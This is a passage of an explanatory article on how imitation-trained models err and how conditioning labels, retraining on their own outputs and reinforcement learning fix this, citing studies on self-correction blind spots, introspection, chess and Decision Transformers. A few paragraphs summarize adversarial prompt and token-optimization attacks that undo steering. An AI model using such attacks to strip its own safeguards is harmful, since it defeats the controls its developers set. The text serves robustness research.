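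Tsui defines the blind spot as one minus the ratio of a model's success rate when the mistake is in its own reply to its success rate when the mistake is in the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's mistake but only 28 percent of the time after the same mistake in its own reply has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average for 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning was 64.5 percent. This agrees with the earlier finding in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that changing only the role tokens changed how often models pointed out an error.

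These experiments don't show how often models miss their own mistakes in normal use, because the researchers wrote or selected the mistakes. Tsui also collected real errors that models had left uncorrected. When he moved them into the user's message, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the errors they could have caught, since models may have missed the rest for lack of knowledge. The experiment also can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position, because the model has to correct a mistake in its own reply in the middle of its turn.

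Tsui traces the blind spot to the fine-tuning data. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in eight collections of training examples. In the ordinary collections, the median example had none. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. He then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning-model text, which reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Adding "Wait" after the mistake, with no training, reduced the blind spot by 89 percent on average across the 14 models.

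The mixture formula can account for both results. In carefully edited demonstrations, a statement in the assistant's turn is nearly always true, so a good clone should continue as if it were. Writers use "Wait" when they have noticed a problem, so the word shifts the weight to texts in which a correction follows. On this reading, the models infer too much from their own words because their demonstrators made so few visible mistakes. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a new session as a workaround, so that the work arrives as outside input. The paper doesn't measure the blind spot directly, so it offers no direct evidence that this is why a new session might help.

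### Can a model tell which words it chose?

The prefix doesn't record which tokens the model sampled, but the network's internal activity may contain some trace of it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by inserting a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", into replies from several versions of Anthropic's Claude and then asking the model about it. In his example, Claude Opus 4.1 described the word as an accident. When he repeated the test but added the activity pattern that represents "bread" to the network's processing of the text before the word, the model accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for writing it.

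The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activity as well as on the words. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in some other versions. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable in current models, and that artificially adding activity puts a model in an unnatural situation.

Even a model that reliably recognizes "1874" as its own word still has to learn that choosing it is no evidence about the bridge. Under teacher forcing, the network is often unsure of the next token, and the token that follows comes from someone who knew. Ordinary training therefore teaches it to treat such tokens as informative. It can learn otherwise only from examples that pair its own guesses with the facts.

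### Training with an informed demonstrator

Ortega and colleagues' fix needs a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact and is present during training. In the box game with two tries, the model first opens a box, say box 1. The demonstrator then states which box they would have opened, say box 2, and the model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to box 2. But the game continues from the model's choice, so the model finds the frog, trains on that observation with ordinary log-loss, and makes its second choice, which the demonstrator again corrects.

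Over many games, the demonstrator's first choice is each box half the time, so the model keeps choosing at random. The model finds a prize half the time, so it learns to predict a prize with probability ½. After a frog, the demonstrator always names the other box. The model thus learns the predictions that intervention gives, without anyone programming the do-calculus into it. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the loss depends on what the demonstrator would have done.

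The procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger's advantage over ordinary cloning shrinks as the clone gets better at predicting the demonstrator, but auto-suggestive delusions remain even in a perfect predictor trained on unlimited recordings.

Recordings can't replace the demonstrator. If the model opens box 1 but the demonstrator in the recording opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what the model would have found. Switching to a recording in which the demonstrator opened box 1 first doesn't work, because in those games the prize was in box 1. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem. For text, the informed demonstrators would be the writers of the corpus, who are not available.

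### Retraining a model on its own outputs

Douglas and colleagues show that the model doesn't need an informed demonstrator if it trains on its own attempts and their outcomes. If it plays the box game 1,000 times, it finds about 500 prizes, and training on these games lowers its predicted chance of a prize after opening a box from certainty to about ½. They prove more generally that when the model chooses without access to the hidden fact, its choice and that fact are independent in the new data, so ordinary next-token prediction learns the same probabilities that an intervention would give.

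The real environment has to supply the outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if developers simply add a model's text to its training corpus, the next model will learn to confirm the same delusions. A thousand generated pages that name Maxwell as the author, each with an invented title page, would reinforce the error.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a padlock with 15 on-off switches. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so they flipped only the switches that were wrong and always opened the lock. The model was a tiny three-layer Decision Transformer, a network that trains on records of games together with their outcomes and then generates moves when given a marker for the outcome the user wants.

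After training on the experts' games, the model would flip some of the last five switches and predict that the lock was open. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, flipping them one after another tries only four of the eight combinations, but the model predicted success with near certainty. The researchers then had the model play, labeled its failed games as failures, and trained it on the games it had played.

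| Training | Delusion measure | Games in which the lock opened |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Experts' games, then its own | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | Not reported | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is the KL divergence between the model's predictions of success and the true probabilities. It fell to about an eighth, while the share of locks opened hardly changed. Retraining mainly corrected the model's predictions about its choices. It couldn't improve the choices much, because the only way to find the last five digits was to try them. A player who flips each unknown switch at most once tries at most six of the 32 combinations, or 19 percent.

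In a second experiment, Douglas and colleagues used tic-tac-toe to study a related problem, in which a model chooses moves as if a weaker player would make its later ones. Nothing is hidden on a tic-tac-toe board, so this experiment tests retraining but not auto-suggestive delusion. They trained a network with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, asked it for winning games against a random opponent, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. When it moved first, its average score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw) rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first retraining and 0.83 after the second.

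Neither experiment shows how much auto-suggestive delusion contributes to hallucination in large language models. In the padlock experiment, the researchers draw a single hidden fact anew for each game, and a clear signal shows when a guess is right. Douglas and colleagues' theory of the cure also starts from such simple cases, and they leave tests on full-scale language models to future work. When a chatbot says who wrote a paper, usually nothing in the conversation reveals whether it was right. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check comes closest to the padlock experiment, because the reward depends on the real answer.

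The evidence on models with more of this training is mixed. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, and in a few cases they did better after mistakes in their own replies than after mistakes by the user. That fits the proposed cure, but his fine-tuning experiment produced much of the same improvement from recorded corrections, without any feedback on the model's own attempts. Kumaran and colleagues, however, found that o1-preview still held on to the answers it could see, in a small test with 150 questions per condition.

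## Can a model be told to imitate only the best writers?

When Douglas and colleagues asked their tic-tac-toe network for a winning game, the request alone raised its average score as first player from 0.57 to 0.71. Developers can ask a language model for good text in the same way, using a method called conditional training. They label each training text with its source, its quality or how well things turned out, and later ask for text with the best label.

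### What a label changes

The label is one more token in the prefix, so the training loss stays the same. The model learns p(token | prefix, label) instead of p(token | prefix), and Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(token | prefix, good) = p(token | prefix) × p(good | prefix, token) / p(good | prefix)

Multiplying both sides by p(good | prefix) shows why, since each side becomes the probability that this token comes next and the text is good. The label therefore multiplies each token's ordinary probability by a ratio that is above 1 if texts that continue with that token are good more often than average for that prefix.

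Suppose many web pages contain the words "To stop a nosebleed, tilt your head", followed by "back" (a common mistake) or "forward" (the right advice). Reviewers label some of the pages as good.

| Next word | Share of all pages | Share of these pages that reviewers call good | Probability given "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| back | 60% | 10% | 18% |
| forward | 40% | 70% | 82% |

Overall, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 34 percent of the pages are good, so the ratio for "forward" is 0.70/0.34, or about 2. A perfect clone of the whole corpus gives the right advice 40 percent of the time without the label and 82 percent of the time with it. Even with the label, the clone is wrong 18 percent of the time because the reviewers approved some pages that contain the mistake.

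A label has no effect if good and bad texts continue the same way. For example, an accuracy label wouldn't help with the date of the unnamed bridge, because all the writers had looked up the year.

A developer could also delete the pages that aren't good and train on the rest. With unlimited data, this would produce the same distribution as conditional training, since 82 percent of the good pages use "forward" either way. But real training data is limited, and filtering would discard 66 percent of these pages, along with whatever the network could learn from them about grammar, noses and first aid. Conditional training keeps them and uses the label to separate the patterns in good pages from those in bad ones.

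### Good and bad sentences

CTRL, from 2019, was an early language model of this kind. Its developers put a control code, such as the name of the source, in front of each pretraining document, according to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025). A user could then steer the model's writing by starting the prompt with a different code.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared quality labels with filtering. The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, for three separate goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as phone numbers, and following Python's official style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and a special token in front of it marked it as good or bad. To generate text, the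 researchers started the model with the "good" token. They found that labeling each sentence worked much better than labeling whole documents.

The offensiveness score was the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to 4,096 samples. Ordinary pretraining scored 0.0141 and conditional training 0.0011, about 13 times lower. Filtering also worked well, and on Python style it beat conditional training. But on personal information and Python style, filtering moved the model's output further from GPT-3's than any other method did. GPT-3, a much larger model, served as the standard of general ability. Three other methods did worse overall: the unlikelihood penalty of Welleck and colleagues and two schemes that give high-scoring text more weight in the loss.

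Conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on language tests, but not on writing working programs, where filtering came closer. Samples from conditional training were also somewhat less varied. The same scorer supplied the labels and graded the samples, so some of the improvement could come from text that it wrongly scores as harmless.

The labels worked best when the model had them from the start. In the test on personal information, where lower scores are better, a model that trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013. A model that trained normally for the first half and with labels for the second scored 0.0018, and the gap was wider when only the last tenth of training had labels. Models pretrained with labels also held up better when another language model wrote prompts to provoke bad output, but their scores kept getting worse through all ten rounds of this attack, with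 no sign of leveling off.

### Labels for the source

Quality labels require a scorer, but a page's web address comes with the page. Gao and colleagues put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90 percent of pretraining and excluded it from the loss. For the last 10 percent, which they call the cooldown, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. The models had 1.6 billion parameters, and the table shows their average scores on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning.

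| Pretraining | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Ordinary, on documents that a quality classifier selected | 160 billion | 56.0 |
| Ordinary | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| With web addresses, then cooldown | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| With web addresses throughout | 160 billion | 50.3 |

The addresses helped as much as training on 50 percent more data. The difference is only one point, and the researchers trained each model once, but the addresses also helped with three other model sizes and two other text collections.

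Replacing each address with a random string gave the same 56.7. Marking which documents came from the same place therefore seems to have been enough, and the benefit didn't depend on recognizing Wikipedia as reliable. In the mixture formula, a document's source is information about the writer that the model would otherwise have to infer from the text.

The last row of the table shows the drawback of supplying that information every time. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied artificial texts generated from formal grammars and found that labels made models worse at inferring the source from a short context. If the label always names the source, a model gets little training in recognizing it from the first few sentences, so it does badly when the label is missing.

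*Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained labels, such as full quality scores or web addresses, sped up pretraining, while coarse categories made no noticeable difference. Using both addresses and scores gave faster early progress, but the final model was no better than one trained without labels. These results are about how quickly a model learns. Coarse labels can still be useful for steering it, as Korbak and colleagues' two tokens were.

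Web addresses can steer a model too. Gao and colleagues gave their model questions about everyday knowledge with no worked examples. It answered 54.7 percent correctly without an address, 60.9 percent when the question followed a trivia site's address, and 53.6 percent when it followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They also made up an address to suit each of the ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com, which raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2. The same addresses hardly affected the model with ordinary pretraining.

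### Labels that the text can't override

When a label is just another token in the prefix, later text can outweigh it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to infer the source from the text, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can make it start writing like Reddit. If the source is a separate input, the model predicts p(token | prefix, Wikipedia) and doesn't need to infer the source.

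The real network still has to learn what Wikipedia text looks like after a Reddit-like beginning, a combination it rarely encounters. Castillo and colleagues therefore joined pieces of different documents during pretraining, which made the text harder to predict from the prefix and made the labels more useful. Their 844 labels, derived from features in another model's internal activity, describe the topic and style of the coming passage, not its quality. A separate part of the network reads the labels, and its computation doesn't depend on the text. In use, the model predicts the labels for its own next passage, and a user can override them.

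They tested this by steering models towards a concept and then letting an attacker add text to the prompt to undo the steering. A judge model scored how much of the concept remained in the replies. The table gives the share of the original concept score that remained after an attack by a language model that revised its text up to eight times.

| Model and method | Concept score that remained |
|---|---|
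| Their 3-billion-parameter model, steered by labels | 92% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow steering instructions in the prompt | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, steered by a prompt | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, steered by a prompt | 19% |

Fine-tuning closed most of the gap here, but when a stronger attacker could optimize artificial tokens against the network directly, the fine-tuned Pythia kept only 33 to 42 percent, while the labeled model kept 81 percent. An attacker who could also write into the network's deeper layers removed most of the steering from the labeled model too.

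It is a weaker model in general. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 35.0 percent, compared with 38.6 for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57.0 for Qwen, which had trained on far more text. Castillo and colleagues say it trailed Pythia because they repeated their 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. They did so partly because labeling enough text to avoid any repetition would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

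*Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses the other factor in the formula, the probability of the label given the text. It inserts a warning token at random positions in unsafe passages and never in safe ones, so the model learns to predict the token wherever the text is unsafe. During generation, a version of beam search avoids continuations after which the token is likely, even though the user hasn't asked for good text.

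### Skill at chess

People disagree about which writers are best, but chess players have ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter network on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the network learned only to predict the next character. It never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings, but 99.8 percent of its moves were legal.

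Karvonen then trained linear classifiers on the network's internal activity. One identified which piece, if any, stood on a given square with 99.6 percent accuracy. Another classified White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent when the classifier used the activity of an untrained network of the same kind. Knowing a player's strength helps predict the next move, so training with log-loss rewarded the network for inferring it, much as it rewards a language model for inferring a writer's spelling habits.

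The inferred skill also affected how well the network played. Karvonen averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference between the averages as a "skill vector". He then added this vector to the network's activity, or subtracted it, during games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level. Some of the games began with 20 random moves. The table shows the share of points the network won, with a draw counting half.

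| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Random moves look like very weak play, and the skill classifier rated 99.4 percent of games with them as weak. The network probably continued these games as a weak player would, although it could play better. Adding the vector works like a label for good play, and it recovered much of the lost strength. It helped much less in normal games, perhaps because the players in the data had an average rating of 1690, already above the network's own level.

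Similarly, Korbak and colleagues note that a language model given messy code to finish tends to continue in the same style, even if the programmer wants clean code.

### Playing better than the teachers

A label can only select from the writers in the corpus, but a clone can sometimes outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess networks on Lichess games between players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They estimated each network's rating from 300 games against Stockfish. With a sampling temperature close to zero, so that the networks nearly always chose their most probable move, the 1000 and 1300 networks reached about 1500, but the 1500 network did not exceed the limit of its training data.

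Their explanation is that a low temperature works like a majority vote among the players. Suppose every position has four moves, one of which is best. Anna always finds it in the opening and picks at random in the endgame, and Ben does the reverse. If half of all positions are openings and half are endgames, each player finds the best move 62.5 percent of the time.

A perfect clone of both players that samples normally picks the best move with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 in every position, so it plays as well as they do on average. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that such a clone never beats the best player if every player contributes equally in every position, because its average reward is the average of theirs. But each of the three worse moves has a probability of only 0.125, so a clone that always takes the most probable move plays perfectly.

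The vote works only if the players make different mistakes. In the nosebleed example, 60 percent of the pages make the same mistake, so always taking the most probable word would give the wrong advice every time. With the label "good", "forward" becomes the most probable word, and a low temperature would then make the right advice certain. The label can correct a mistake that most pages share, while a low temperature corrects mistakes that vary from writer to writer. In long prose, a low temperature also causes the repetition that Holtzman and colleagues found.

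Zhang and colleagues looked at where the improvement came from in the network trained on players rated below 1000. It chose Stockfish's top move 22.6 percent of the time with normal sampling and 29.6 percent of the time at the lowest temperature. Lowering the temperature raised the probability of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose mostly through occasional blunders, which differ from one player to another.

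They suggest that the third network failed to surpass its data because stronger players make more similar moves. The moves in its training games did vary less, but they could measure this only in positions that occur often, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Three networks are also too few to establish the pattern. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

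### Asking for a high score

Lili Chen and others introduced the Decision Transformer in 2021, and Douglas and colleagues used it for their padlock. It applies conditional training to reinforcement learning. The label at each step is the return, the total reward still to come, and the user later asks for the return they want. The training is behavioral cloning with this label as one more input, and no part of it compares actions or tries new ones.

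The same formula applies, with the return R instead of "good":

p(action | state, R) = p(action | state) × p(R | state, action) / p(R | state)

If nobody in the data ever achieved a return of R from this state, the right side is zero divided by zero, and the network's output depends on how it happens to generalize. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the return these networks achieve follows the return the user requests up to about the best in the data, and that performance drops sharply when the user requests more.

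The web addresses that Gao and colleagues invented weren't in the training data either, and they worked slightly better than no address. But an address such as www.factquizmaster.com resembles those of real trivia sites, so the network had similar examples to generalize from. It has no such examples when it is asked to write better than anyone in the corpus.

### When the best results were luck

A return can also mislead when it is in the data. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which a player chooses among a safe option and two gambles, and the recorded players chose each a third of the time. The safe option always returns 1. One gamble has a 50% chance of returning 1, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. The other gamble never returns exactly 1.

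A user asks for a return of 1, the sensible request. Among the recordings with that return, the share of players who gambled is

(⅓ × ½) / (⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × 1) = ⅓.

The model therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17. More data wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the recordings perfectly. Selecting the games that ended well removed every game in which the gamble failed, so the gamble always works in the remaining data.

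Paster and colleagues prove that, with perfect learning, a model can reliably reach a goal if and only if the goal carries no information about chance events. Formally, the probability of each next state, given the states and actions so far, must be the same whether or not we know that the goal was reached. This condition always holds in a game without chance, which explains why the method did well on many standard tests, where little or nothing is random.

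The proposed remedy, ESPER, labels each recording with the average return of its group instead of its own return. One network sorts the recordings into groups, and an adversarial training step keeps the groups from revealing how the chance events turned out. In the gambling example, the groups would be the three choices, so the risky gamble would be labeled −2.5 and the safe option 1. The table compares ESPER with ordinary conditioning on the return and with CQL, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action from the recordings. The best possible average is 1 in each task.

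| Task | Return as the label | Average return as the label (ESPER) | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

For text, the risk depends on what the label measures. Whether a sentence is offensive depends on its words, so luck doesn't affect Korbak and colleagues' labels. But if someone labeled investment advice by whether the reader made money, a model asked for good advice would recommend lottery tickets too often, because every ticket labeled good had won.

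### The three-cards game

Douglas and colleagues describe a further problem, which concerns the player's own later moves. In their game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the other cards are. Starting with a diamond and playing a heart later loses.

The training data come from players who choose every card at random. After a diamond, such a player wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which happens a quarter of the time. After a heart, the player wins half the time. Among the winning games, the share that began with a heart is

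P(heart | win) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ¼) = ⅔.

A model that has learned these games perfectly and is asked to win therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. If it starts with a diamond, it always wins, since every winning game that began with a diamond continued with two more. After a heart it wins only half the time, although the players in its data won more often after a heart than after a diamond. It starts with a heart more often because it chooses the first card as if a random player would choose the rest.

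Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model wins ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ = 67 percent of its games, which is better than the random players' 37.5 percent but far from always winning. Lowering the temperature makes the model play worse. Most winners started with a heart, so a heart is the model's most probable first card, and a model that always starts with a heart wins half the time.

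Luck is part of the problem here as well. If chance didn't decide whether a heart wins, every winning game in the data would show a sure way to win. ESPER's labels could in principle be enough to solve the game, since three diamonds have an average return of 1 and any game that starts with a heart averages ½.

The remedy that Douglas and colleagues propose is the same one they used for the padlock, training the model on its own games. After a diamond, the model now always wins, so diamonds make up a larger share of the winning games each time:

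| Model | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to win, after training on random players | 33% | 67% |
| After retraining on its own games once | 50% | 75% |
| Twice | 67% | 83% |
| Three times | 80% | 90% |

They prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy in any game that has a limited number of steps and ends in a win or a loss, as long as the first policy gives every action some probability in every state.

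Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence may be part of why language models need careful prompts to do well, but they tested it only on tic-tac-toe. If, for instance, most people who attempt an elegant proof get stuck halfway, a model asked for a correct proof might tend to begin with a clumsier method, even if it could finish the elegant one.

### The same reward in reinforcement learning

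Reinforcement learning would use the same record of wins and losses differently. With the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, the best policy again multiplies the base probability, here of each sequence of cards, by exp(β × average reward), whereas asking the model for a win multiplies it by the sequence's chance of winning. The random players are the base model, so each of the eight sequences starts at 12.5 percent.

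| Method | Three diamonds | Heart first | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Asking for a win | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 5 | 74% | 24% | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 10 | 97% | 3% | 99% |

A sequence that wins half the time keeps half its weight when the user asks for a win. Four such sequences start with a heart, so together they outweigh the single sequence that always wins. With reinforcement learning, the developer can favor the sequence that always wins as strongly as they want by weakening the penalty. But as in the junk example, a weak penalty also removes answers that are nearly as good.

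The table shows the best policy under each objective, but training may not move straight towards it. At first, REINFORCE also pushes the model towards hearts, because a model that still plays the later cards at random wins more often after a heart. The average push on the log-odds of a diamond is then ½ × ½ × (¼ − ½), or −1/16. But the model also learns from its own wins to follow a diamond with more diamonds. Once it chooses each later diamond more than about 71 percent of the time, it wins more than half of the games that start with a diamond, and REINFORCE begins to push the first card towards diamonds.
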